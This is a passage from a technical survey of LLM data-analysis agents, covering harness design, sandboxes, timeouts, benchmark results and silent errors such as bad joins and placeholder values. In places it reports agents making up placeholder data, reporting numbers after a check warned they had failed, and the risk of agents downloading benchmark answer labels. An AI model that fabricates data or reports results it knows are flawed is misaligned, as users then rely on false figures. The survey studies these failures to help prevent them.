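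Two designs combine the approaches. One lets the agent write code freely but gives it written instructions for a particular program. *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) does this for four visualization programs, because coding agents that did not know the documentation well tended to misuse the programs' functions. The other lets the model call fixed tools from its own code, so that it can call them in a loop, filter the results and add them up.

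Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, tested this second design on 240 simulated everyday requests, such as buying a shopping list as cheaply as possible from several stores. The 100 main requests need about 88 tool calls each on average. The same tools were available in every condition:

| Model | One tool call at a time | Code, fresh session each time | Code, persistent session |
|---|---|---|---|
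| GPT-5.4 | 18.6% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 83.9% | 80.6% |

Without code, every result goes back to the model, which has to filter and do arithmetic in text. Mao and colleagues built their benchmark around requests that need many calls, which favors code, but analyzing a table of a million rows favors it too. Fixed tools make more sense when users ask a narrow range of questions and a wrong method would have serious consequences.

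### A persistent kernel or a fresh script

An agent can run its code in a persistent kernel or write a fresh script at each step. In a persistent kernel, it loads a file once and then works on the copy in memory. A fresh script, the approach DS-STAR uses, starts from nothing and reads the file again. This takes longer, but the last script contains every operation that led to the answer, so anyone can rerun it.

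A kernel can produce errors that fresh scripts cannot. Suppose an agent has loaded the table of orders and runs this code:

```python
orders["amount"] = orders["amount"] * 1.10   # euros to dollars
monthly = orders.groupby("mnth")["amount"].sum()
print(monthly)
```

The second line crashes because the column is called "month". The agent corrects the spelling and runs all three lines again. But the first line had already run, so the kernel converts the amounts twice and every total is 10% too high. Nothing in the output shows the mistake. A fresh script would have reloaded the original amounts and printed the right totals.

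If the saved notebook leaves out a cell that crashed, a colleague who runs it from top to bottom can get different totals from the ones the agent reported. People who run notebook cells out of order face a similar problem.

Mao and colleagues argue that this kind of hidden state matters less for agents than for people, because an agent's cells run in the order they appear in its history. The model can therefore work out what each variable contains. But the code in the currency example also runs in order, and the model still has to detect that the first line ran twice. That line may be missing if the history has been shortened. DA-Agent, for example, keeps only the last 15 steps.

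How well an agent tracks variables also depends on the model. *CaveAgent* (2026) tested models on 40-turn sessions in which they had to keep household devices or a financial account in the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2 made no mistakes, while other models became less accurate. The later discussion of long sessions covers what happens to data analysis agents when the harness resets the kernel.

The ReAct harness that Ma and colleagues built for Gemini 3.1 Pro stores the result of every query or script under a name. Later scripts can read these results but not overwrite them, so an agent that repeats a currency conversion starts from the original amounts each time.

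The time saved by a kernel matters most with large files. Many of the files in AgenticDataBench's marketing tasks are about 1 GB or larger. Sun, Zhong and colleagues credit Smolagents' shared notebook session for its top score on these tasks. The other three harnesses often wrote a separate script for each step, reloaded the data in each one and ran out of time. Averaged over the three models, Smolagents scored 42.8%, Claude Code 37.8%, DA-Agent 36.5% and Codex 26.9%.

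The advantage varied by model and task, though. Smolagents led the next-best harness by 8.1 points with Kimi-K2.5, but by only 0.5 with Qwen3.5 and 1.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The online shopping tasks are also data-heavy, at about 2.6 GB each, but Codex with Kimi-K2.5 got the best result on them (36.3%, against 35.8% for the best Smolagents run). Better code can also avoid some of the reloading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often read only the columns it needed from Parquet files, which store each column separately.

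In Mao and colleagues' tests, a version of the agent with a persistent session raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points, made no real difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly lowered the scores of both Claude models. That version also let the agent look up tool descriptions when it needed them and added notes from earlier failures, so the results give only a rough idea of what persistence alone adds. It saved tokens, cutting Claude Sonnet 4.6's use from 218,000 per task to 112,000.

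Models can also learn to depend on one kind of session. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, trained versions of the small model Qwen3-8B on example runs, some with a persistent session and some with one that reset after every step. In the main task, the agent had to inspect 40 to 65 items with hidden properties and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit.

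An agent trained with persistent variables reached 77% of the best possible value when its variables persisted and 61% when they were reset. With resets it used 4.4 times as many tokens, because it kept trying to use variables that no longer existed and then had to rebuild them. An agent trained on resets also did worse when the setting changed, scoring 51% with resets and 23% with a persistent session.

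The damage was much worse when May and colleagues limited each piece of code to 25 tool calls. The limit interrupted the agent partway through its inspections, and the reset then erased what it had collected, so it started over and 96% of its inspections were repeats. Its score fell to 7%, compared with 66% for the same agent with a persistent session. Keeping the variables after an interruption recovered only 17% of the loss, apparently because the agent had not learned to resume unfinished work. A larger model without this special training might adapt better.

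### The sandbox, timeouts and large outputs

Code written by a model can delete files, send private data elsewhere or use up a computer's memory. Harnesses therefore often run it in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. AgenticDataBench and the ReAct harness in DAB both use Docker, which runs a program in a separate container with its own files and software.

Some harnesses rely on other protections. According to Valente, Codex uses the operating system's sandboxing features, while OpenCode runs commands directly on the user's computer. Ark also runs directly on the computer, but it works on a temporary copy of the project, offers the model only five tools and asks the user before it changes any file. Such a small set of tools does not suit an agent that has to write its own analysis code, so that agent depends more on its sandbox for protection.

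A strict sandbox also limits the analysis. Ma and colleagues turned off network access in DAB, partly because agents could have downloaded the correct labels for a news dataset. Their Python container for Gemini 3.1 Pro had only two data-processing libraries, pandas and PyArrow. One DAB question requires a chi-square statistic, which measures whether two categories are related, and an agent without a statistics library has to code the calculation itself. In AgenticDataBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to install established statistics packages instead of writing its own versions, and Sun, Zhong and colleagues count this among its strengths.

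Most harnesses also stop code that runs for too long. In AgenticDataBench, DA-Agent allowed one minute per step and Smolagents five. Claude Code and Codex adjusted the limit for each step, within a total of 60 minutes per task. DAB allowed ten minutes per tool call.

Code can add up a column within a minute, but training a predictive model on a table with many columns often takes longer. When DA-Agent's time limit cut off the training, the agent switched to a simpler model that could finish in time. Sun, Zhong and colleagues found that DA-Agent did consistently worse than the other harnesses at training predictive models, whichever language model it used. A user who sees only the final result would not know that the agent chose its method because of a time limit. Longer limits do not reliably solve this problem, as the later discussion of stopping explains.

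Timeouts are especially wasteful for large programs. If a script running in a new process times out near the end, it loses any results it hasn't saved. A persistent kernel can keep the variables from the lines that finished, but only if the harness interrupts the code without restarting the session.

The remaining limit is on how much output the model receives. When DAB's ReAct harness writes a long result to a file, the model receives the first 10,000 characters and the file's name. The model's next script can then process the whole file. A query can therefore return a million rows without filling the context window, although the model receives only the first few.

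### Four harnesses and three models

Sun, Zhong and colleagues tested twelve combinations, pairing each of four harnesses with each of three models. In the table, a successful step is one that ran without an error, even if its result was wrong.

| Harness | Model | Score | Steps per task | Successful steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | Qwen3.5 | 47.1% | 18.1 | 94.6% | $0.07 |
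| Smolagents | Kimi-K2.5 | 43.8% | 21.2 | 88.1% | $0.26 |
| Smolagents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 24.0 | 97.0% | $1.66 |
| DA-Agent | Qwen3.5 | 44.4% | 20.2 | 95.5% | $0.06 |
| DA-Agent | Kimi-K2.5 | 44.8% | 17.1 | 94.1% | $0.11 |
| DA-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.1% | 13.6 | 91.9% | $0.52 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5 | 40.9% | 28.1 | 93.1% | $0.12 |
| Claude Code | Kimi-K2.5 | 44.3% | 23.9 | 93.9% | $0.32 |
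| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.6% | 16.8 | 96.7% | $0.47 |
| Codex | Qwen3.5 | 39.9% | 26.1 | 91.1% | $0.10 |
| Codex | Kimi-K2.5 | 48.8% | 40.2 | 59.5% | $0.19 |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 20.0 | 92.2% | $0.76 |

The best combination, Codex with Kimi-K2.5, also had by far the lowest share of successful steps. It tried several approaches quickly and used the errors to decide which to pursue. About 24 of its 40 steps ran without an error, close to the 22 with the same model in Claude Code, so the failed steps were in addition to a normal amount of working code. The failed steps were also cheap. Codex with Kimi-K2.5 used almost three times as many tokens as Smolagents with the same model but cost less, because most of them were input tokens, which cost much less than output tokens.

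Failed steps alone do not mean that a run is going badly. Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of all, even though 92.2% of its steps succeeded. It often stopped before producing a solution, and it did not benefit from Codex's automatic shortening of long histories.

Other combinations failed for different reasons. Qwen3.5 in Codex passed invalid settings to tools and made small mistakes in commands, such as missing quotation marks, which it often failed to fix. These errors look like Kimi-K2.5's failed steps in the data, but they did not lead to progress. The share of successful steps therefore can't be used to tell useful attempts from repeated mistakes.

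The harness can also change a model's cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 1.5 times as much as Kimi-K2.5 in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models, but four to six times as much in the other harnesses. None of the three models is its developer's newest, and the best match between model and harness may change with each release.

### One large program or many small ones

An agent can inspect the data, join the tables and calculate the answer in one program, or it can do each of these in a separate step. DAB shows a clear difference in working style:

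| Model and harness | Model calls per question | Python runs per question | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.3 | 2.3 | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in ReAct | 23.4 | 13.8 | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 30.5 | 11.2 | 48% | $705 |

GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands. On one question about software vulnerabilities, Claude explored the database in five Python runs and GPT-5.5 in one. Ma and colleagues conclude that larger programs are more cost-efficient.

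There is a good reason to expect this, because every extra model call sends the history again. Suppose the starting prompt has *P* tokens and the run adds *T* tokens of code and output, spread evenly over *n* calls. The total input is then about

*nP* + *T*(*n* − 1)/2

With a 5,000-token prompt and 30,000 tokens of new text, 30 calls send about 585,000 tokens in total, and 16 calls send about 305,000. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price.

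But DAB does not isolate the effect of program size, because the models, harnesses and prices all differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the most Python scripts and was the cheapest. GPT-5.5 cost less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in total, but it cost more on 10 of the 17 datasets. Its lower total comes from four expensive datasets, especially the vulnerability records, where it cost $150 and Claude cost $269. Large programs may save the most money when the agent would otherwise read a lot of text into its context.

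Ma and colleagues also ran three models in the same ReAct harness on 54 of the cheaper questions. GPT-5.2 answered 29% correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. Accuracy therefore varied by model even with the same harness, but this test cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it included neither.

AgenticDataBench offers some support for writing large programs in its property-market tasks, which combine several data sources and require complicated calculations. Sun, Zhong and colleagues report that DA-Agent wrote large blocks of code for these tasks, while the other harnesses worked in small pieces that produced inconsistent results. DA-Agent with Kimi-K2.5 scored highest, at 25.0%. But with the other two models it scored only 19.3% and 17.8%, and Smolagents did better on average (22.7% against 20.7%). The study also lists large blocks of inefficient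 code among Qwen3.5's problems in Codex.

A large program has the same weakness as a plan fixed in advance, because the agent writes all of it before seeing any results. Smaller steps give the agent more chances to notice a problem such as a join that matches nothing. A sensible compromise is to explore in small steps and then write the full calculation as one program that prints the number of rows after each join and filter.

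Agents could also save rounds by running independent lookups at the same time. About half of GPT-5.5's tool calls in DAB were exploratory, such as listing a table's columns, and many of these did not depend on each other. Yet each of the three agents made several calls at once in fewer than 10% of its turns.

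## Reading the output, and errors that go unseen

The model evaluates each step from the observation alone, so nothing prompts the agent to look for a mistake that leaves no trace there.

### What the model sees after the code runs

| What the code produces | What the model receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | The number | Every row behind it |
| A long table in pandas | By default, the first five and last five rows | Anything odd in the middle |
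| Text longer than the harness allows | The beginning, often with the name of a file that holds the rest | Everything after the cut, unless the agent opens the file |
| A crash | A traceback with the type of error and the line | The cause, if it lies in the data or in an earlier line |
| A chart | An image, or only a file name if the harness doesn't pass images on | Mistakes that show only in the picture |
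| A variable that the code never prints | Nothing | All of it |

The model also chooses what to print and fetch, so it can leave out data it needs. In one DAB run that Ma and colleagues describe, the agent fetched book reviews with a limit of 200 rows and books with a limit of 500. Such limits are sensible during exploration, but the agent used the shortened tables in its final calculation, even though the question covered every book.

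Some chart errors are obvious to a person looking at the picture but invisible to an agent that reads only text. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a bar chart from AgentPoirot, an earlier agent that looks for patterns in business data. A coding error had given every bar the same height. The paper's own system, also called DataSage, sends each chart to a model that can read images, and it scored lower without this step.

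### Crashes and silent errors

The same wrong assumption can cause a visible crash or a silent error, and the crash is better because somebody will investigate it. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, describes the task of calculating monthly returns for the S&P 500 from a file that lists all of a date's member companies in one cell, separated by commas. A model that expects one column per company may fail to read the file and return nothing. If its code takes the first company in each cell, it returns a normal-looking table that follows a single stock.

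Eliminating crashes therefore improves results less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o as the model, AgentPoirot's code ran without an error 95.17% of the time and DataSage's 99.50%. But AgentPoirot scored 0.33 and DataSage 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an agent's findings match a reference list, so most of the expected findings were still missing or wrong.

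A physics experiment shows the same pattern in more detail. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025), an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each step of a three-step Higgs boson measurement 219 times. When the code crashed, the harness returned the error message and allowed up to five corrections. The agent still failed 93 times at preparing the data, 25 times at separating signal from background and 57 times at sorting events into categories.

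In 41 of these 175 failures, every data weight was zero. Weights set how much each collision counts, so any weighted total was also zero. In 23, the agent made up placeholder data, and in 28 the code ran but did something other than the task required. These three kinds make up just over half of the failures, and all of them can happen without a traceback. The physicists caught them by comparing each output with a reference solution, which a user with a new question does not have.

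### The order-value example

The agent in the first section reported a mean order value of 94.95 for a file of 1,000 orders. In 50 of the rows, the amount is −1, which whoever built the file used as a code for "missing". The other 950 orders average 100, and the agent's code averaged all of them together:

(950 × 100 + 50 × (−1)) / 1,000 = 94.95

If the 50 cells had been empty, pandas would have skipped them and returned 100. But −1 is an ordinary number, so it went into the mean. One more line would have exposed the problem:

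```python
print(orders["amount"].describe())
```

This prints the number of values, the mean, the minimum, the quartiles and the maximum. The minimum is −1, which is an implausible value for an order. The other figures look normal. The quartiles barely move because only 5% of the rows are affected. A count of empty cells would have been zero.

The agent still has to work out what −1 means. A negative amount could be a refund, and dropping refunds would be a mistake of its own. Fifty identical values of exactly −1 point to a code, which the agent could confirm by printing the most frequent values or reading the documentation. It can then leave those rows out:

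```python
print(orders.loc[orders["amount"] != -1, "amount"].mean())   # 100.0
```

Agents often miss problems of this kind. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *RADAR*, which is unrelated to the system of the same name in the planning section, from 53 clean tables with a question about each. They damaged the tables in one of five ways: empty cells, placeholders such as −1 or 9999, implausible extremes, mixed formats such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds", or contradictions between columns, such as a trip that ends before it starts. The damage touched at most 10% of the rows but always made any calculation that ignored it wrong.

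When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 100% on the clean tables, but its performance dropped by 59% on the damaged ones. Models had particular trouble with contradictions between columns, which no check of a single column can find. o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The tables were small, though. The largest was about 16,000 tokens, and an agent working with company data has far more places to miss something.

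### Common silent errors

Joins cause many silent errors. In one case from Liu and colleagues, AgentPoirot had to measure the effect of a summer marketing campaign on sales. The sales table stored its dates as text, such as "2023-07-01", and the marketing table stored them as date objects. The join matched no rows, and the agent concluded that the campaign had no impact. Current versions of pandas raise an error on many joins between text and dates, which would have been more useful here than an empty result.

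A join can also return too many rows or too few. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying how their rows matched, so the code paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. In another run, an inner join, which keeps only the rows that match in both tables, dropped a year of data.

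Agents also make mistakes when they extract facts from text. In DAB, 84% of the questions depend on values inside free text, and the agents almost always extracted them with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Ma and colleagues found an agent whose pattern for MALE also matched FEMALE, so it recorded the wrong sex for cancer patients. Another agent looked for four-digit numbers beginning with 19 or 20 and took the smallest as a book's year of publication. For a book from 2004, this pattern can return 1932, which is part of the book's ISBN.

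Patterns can miss values as well as match the wrong ones. Dates in DAB's patent records take many forms, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents never wrote a pattern that covered them all. In the main test, none of the three agents answered any patent question correctly.

A mistaken average of averages is harder to recognise. One DAB question asks which decade of publication has the highest average rating. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single five-star review and one with nine three-star reviews. The average of the two books' averages is 4.0, but the average of the ten reviews is 3.2. An agent that first averaged the ratings for each book got the wrong answer. In another setting, a user might want the average of the books' averages, so the agent has to work out which average the question calls for.

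An agent can correctly answer a different question from the one asked. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent reporting total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, and selecting patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. The agent's explanation may not help, because the agent can say it left out trial accounts when its query includes them. In a similar case from Liu and colleagues, AgentPoirot was asked which customer segments had become less profitable, but it calculated the change in revenue across all customers.

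The missing information may also lie outside the data. AgentPoirot noticed that sales in northern China dropped sharply in early February and attributed the drop to random variation. The drop coincided with the Spring Festival. AgentPoirot's calculation was right, and no check of the table could have corrected its conclusion.

Models are much better at noticing some hazards than others. Chen and Arifuzzaman built ten groups of data-preparation tasks with known traps and scored separately whether the agent's values were right and whether it warned the user about the traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the unit conversion at all 19 opportunities, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to do so once. When the data's documentation described a different format from the one in the files, Sonnet missed the mismatch 18 times out of 19, and Haiku missed it all 18 times. Units are a familiar trap, but agents normally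 rely on documentation to learn what the data mean.

### Which errors are most common

For DAB, Ma and colleagues read 30 failed runs on the book-review data and defined a set of failure types. GPT-5 then used these definitions to label 196 trajectories that had ended in a wrong answer, with at most one per question and agent. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 label the same trajectories:

| Failure type | What it means | GPT-5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
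|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | The plan and the data are right, but the code carries the plan out wrongly | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | The plan would give a wrong answer even if the code were perfect | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | The plan is right, but the agent uses the wrong table or column | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | The agent doesn't try to answer | 1% | 1% |

The error types come in the same order with both judges, but faulty implementation leads wrong plans by 26 points with GPT-5 and by only 2 with GPT-5.4. The judges agreed only moderately on the three main types in individual trajectories (kappa between 0.42 and 0.46). One of the researchers labelled 30 trajectories by hand and matched GPT-5 fully on 20, partly on 3 and not at all on 7, though the hand labels gave the same order. The safest conclusion is that these agents usually found the right tables but then chose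 the wrong calculation or carried it out incorrectly.

The definitions of the two largest error types overlap. Ma and colleagues' example of a wrong plan is averaging the per-book averages. Their instructions to the judge give nearly the same mistake, dividing by the number of distinct items instead of the number of records, as an example of faulty implementation, so a judge could reasonably choose either label.

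*CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that first had to find the data. Its 1,009 tasks are based on public notebooks from Kaggle, a data science website. The agent receives a question and a file system with 980 files on average, many of them on related subjects, but isn't told which ones to use. The best result was 61.1%, from GPT-5.5 in a small harness called Mini-SWE-agent.

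The researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen failures by hand. They compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker Kimi-K2.6, both in the harness OpenHands:

| Where the run failed | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code with the wrong logic | 44.0% | 34.7% |
| Finding the right files | 33.0% | 40.7% |
| Crashes, timeouts and missing software | 6.5% | 12.6% |

The remaining failures came from misreading the question or the data. Crashes and similar problems were the smallest group of failures for GPT-5.5 and far from the largest for Kimi-K2.6.

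On 119 harder tasks, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands scored 44.5% when it had to find the files and 68.9% when the prompt named them. Finding the files therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, but almost a third of the answers were still wrong when the prompt named the files. Using the wrong file also causes silent errors, because the code will still run on last year's file or on a similar dataset from another website. Zhang and colleagues point out that later debugging cannot fix the result.

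These results seem to conflict with each other and with those of Zhu and colleagues, who attributed most of the failures of small open models to planning. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks. DAB's agents received a description of every database and notes on how the data had been altered, so they seldom used the wrong table. CODA-BENCH's agents received neither, and trouble finding data was a major cause of failure even for GPT-5.5, one of the three models in the DAB test.

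The papers also define error categories differently. CODA-BENCH counts wrong analysis logic as a code error, but DAB would label many of the same runs "wrong plan". Zhu and colleagues' "planning" category covers most mistakes that are not bugs.

The percentages also depend on the strength of the model, because a labeller usually records one main cause per run. If a weak model picks the wrong file, the labeller can't tell whether its analysis of the right file would also have been wrong. A stronger model gets past that stage, so its later mistakes become visible. The share of code errors can therefore rise as a model improves, even if the model makes fewer of them. For these reasons, the percentages show where a particular agent fails on a particular kind of task, not where agents fail in general.

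### Checks that expose silent errors

A check makes the code print or test something that would look different if the result were wrong. The easiest check is to profile each column before using it by printing its data type, number of empty cells, minimum and maximum, number of distinct values and most frequent values. DataSage does most of this automatically before its analysis begins and also flags duplicate rows. Its developers did not test how much the profile contributes, but DS-STAR scored 18 points higher on DABstep's hard questions with similar file descriptions than without them.

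For joins, the agent should compare the number of rows before and after and count how many found a match. In the marketing example, the code might look like this:

```python
joined = sales.merge(campaigns, on="date", how="left",
                     validate="many_to_one", indicator=True)
matched = (joined["_merge"] == "both").mean()
print(f"{matched:.1%} of sales rows matched a campaign")
assert matched > 0, "no matches: check the date formats"
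```

The `validate` setting stops the code if a date appears more than once in the campaign table, which would duplicate sales. The left join keeps every sale, so no year can disappear. The last line is an assertion, which crashes the program if its condition is false. It turns a silent error into a traceback, which the agent will see on its next call. For text patterns, the agent can similarly count the rows in which the pattern found nothing and print a few of them.

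Range checks rely on facts about the subject, such as that ages lie between 0 and 120 or that shares add up to 100%. They are easy to write but can raise false alarms. For example, a rule against negative amounts would flag valid refunds. All these checks have a bigger weakness when the agent writes them itself, because it will test only for errors it anticipates. An agent that has mistaken issuing_country for the right column will write checks that this column passes.

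Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, runs the checks in the harness instead of leaving them to the model. The agent has to declare the inputs and settings of each operation so that the harness can check them. If an agent tries to join two tables of several rows each without a matching condition, as in the ranking example, RADAR does not run the query until the agent supplies one or confirms that every combination is intended. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values involved and returns its findings with the result. The agent then decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

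RADAR also rejects a filter on a value that does not exist, such as country = 'United States' in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". It must first be sure that it knows every value in the column. Let *d* be the number of distinct values, *L* the list of values that RADAR has retrieved, and *τ* the longest list it will retrieve in full. The list counts as complete only if

0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

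In words, the column is short enough to list, and the list contains each distinct value exactly once. If the preview is partial, a missing value may still be in the column, so RADAR lets the query run.

Across 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. RADAR made fewer even though it answered more often, with 24 runs that delivered no answer compared with 84 for DS-STAR. RADAR also explores files differently from DS-STAR, and tests that removed each part separately showed that both the exploration and the checks helped.

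Errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common kind. A harness can detect that a value is missing from a column, but not that the question was about a different column.

Another approach is to have the agent consider hazards before it starts. Chen and Arifuzzaman added a checking call at the end of the run and a planning call at the start, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. The agent then mentioned 90% of the known traps, up from 74%, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% of the traps without these calls.

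About half of that gain in score came because the new set-up accepted otherwise fine answers that Haiku had wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. Most of the rest came from better first attempts after the planning call, and only 6% came from retries after the final check. The method did not help GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which were too weak to use it. The mention rate is approximate because the scoring software searched the answers for keywords.

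Advance warnings help less when they are not specific to the question. In DAB, removing the notes on how each dataset had been altered changed the accuracy of each of the three agents by at most four points, and two did slightly better without them. One question about sales agents came with a note about damaged identifiers that applied to other questions in the same dataset. The LLM agent had the right answer, assumed it must be wrong because it had not repaired the identifiers, and replaced it with a wrong one.

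An agent may report a wrong result even after a correct warning about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested this with agents that get their data by calling other programs, not by writing analysis code. The harness checked results against rules that must always hold and warned the agent when a result failed. The agent still reported the failed number in 64.4% of the runs where it got this warning.

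A short instruction that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut the share of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, though for some models up to 59% were still wrong. The instruction had no effect without evidence from a check. When the harness itself decided what to do with failed results, the outcome depended much less on the model. With faults in a quarter of the runs, this version answered only 67% of the tasks, but 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% with no protection.

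## Debugging, self-criticism and checking

After every run of code, the agent has to judge the result and decide whether to fix the code, continue, change the plan or stop. Developers call this step reflection, but they use the word for different procedures. Wang and colleagues' survey applies it to reviewer agents, automatic error handling, unit tests, model scores and feedback from people. *ErrorLLM* (2026), which deals with faulty database queries, distinguishes self-debugging, where the model is given the outcome of running the query, from self-correction, where it has only its own reasoning.

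The same separation helps with data analysis, because a judge can find only the errors that its information reveals. Checks from outside the model add another kind:

| Kind of reflection | What the judge has to go on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A traceback or another sign that the code failed | A KeyError names a missing column | It starts only if something fails |
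| Self-criticism | The model's own opinion of its earlier work | "Look at your answer again. Is it right?" | The model may repeat the mistake or spoil a right answer |
| Checking | A second judge, a test or a recomputation | A row count after a join | It finds only what its evidence can show |

The difference is not always obvious in a transcript. When code runs without errors and prints a plausible number, the model has a new result but little evidence that it is right. If the model then writes "this looks correct", that is self-criticism, even though code has just run.

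### How a reflection prompt is built

MLAgentBench, a 2023 test of agents on machine-learning experiments, introduced a response format that later agents borrowed. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, print the version they used. The model has to answer every observation with the same fields in the same order. The last column applies the format to the order-value run from the first section, just after the second script printed 94.95:

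| Field | What the model has to write | In the order-value run |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | What the output means and, after an error, its cause and a way to fix it | The code ran, and the mean is 94.95 |
| Research Plan and Status | The whole plan, with the confirmed result of each finished step | Load the file: done. Calculate the mean: done, 94.95 |
| Fact Check | Every factual statement in the update to the plan, with a label: guessed, or confirmed by the last output | "The mean is 94.95": confirmed |
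| Thought | What it is doing, what to do next and why | The question is answered |
| Action and Action Input | The tool to use and its settings | Final answer: 94.95 |

The plan field makes the model copy its plan into every reply, so the plan stays in its recent context. The prompt also includes the rule that only running code can confirm a performance number, which should stop the model from reporting scores it never measured.

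But the order-value run passes the fact check, because the check tests where a statement came from, and the number did come from the output. The error came from assuming that every amount is a real order value. The plan never states that assumption, so the model never has to label it. A designer could add a field for assumptions, but the model would still list only those it notices.

The ML-Agent experiments compared agents with and without these fields, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained to improve machine-learning scripts. The average improvement over the starting script was larger with the fields on all 12 tasks, for example 33.80% against 13.03% on an image-classification task, though on one task the difference was only 0.01 points.

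The experiment removed the reflection, plan, fact check and thought together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. These agents could also measure the score of each new script, which gave them far better feedback than an agent gets when answering a question about a table.

### Debugging from error messages

Debugging works well on short programming problems. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models 421 Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, ran each solution against the benchmark's tests and returned the error message when it failed. Each model could make up to four repairs. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code uses a variable that does not exist, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the code runs but its output fails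 a test.

A data analysis agent would probably gain less. Nobody has written tests for a new question about a company's sales, so a wrong total produces no error message. Arimbur's loop also changed only code that had failed, so a repair could not make a right answer wrong.

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tests a task closer to data analysis. The models wrote database queries for BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, and repaired only the queries that failed to run. Across ten configurations, the repairs raised scores by 1.24 to 3.72 points.

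The results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, show why the gains were so small. The number of its queries that failed to run fell from 116 to 24, but its score rose by only 1.69 points, or about 26 questions. So roughly two thirds of the repaired queries ran but returned a wrong answer, with no error message to alert the user.

It is easy to see how this happens in pandas. Suppose a date column contains a few entries such as "unknown":

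```python
sales["date"] = pd.to_datetime(sales["date"])                    # crashes
sales["date"] = pd.to_datetime(sales["date"], errors="coerce")   # runs
```

The second line prevents the crash by turning every date pandas can't read into an empty value. A later filter for 2023 then drops those sales. If the unreadable entries are dates in an unusual format, the total is too low, and there is no longer a traceback to help someone find them. The agent should count the empty dates before and after the conversion.

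A traceback usually gives the line that failed, but the model still has to work out why. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether agents that reflect on a failure avoid it later. Agents avoided it significantly more often when, in reflecting, they detected the failure, found the right step and diagnosed the cause correctly. Finding the right step without the right diagnosis was associated with worse results later. The small command errors that Qwen3.5 kept repeating in AgenticDataBench may be an example of this, since the error messages would have pointed to the failing command each time.

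### Self-criticism

Two papers from 2023 made self-criticism popular, and both reported gains from it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al.) had a single model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it several times. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al.) had an agent write notes on a failed attempt and read them before trying again.

Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported much less favorable results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Some of the earlier gains had also depended on using known correct answers to decide when the model should revise. The findings are compatible, because a Reflexion agent receives feedback that its attempt failed, which a model that only rereads its answer lacks.

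Newer models do better, but the result depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their own answers without tools or feedback. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as percentages of all questions:

| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
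|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.64% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.59% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.75% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.92% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.00% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.50% |
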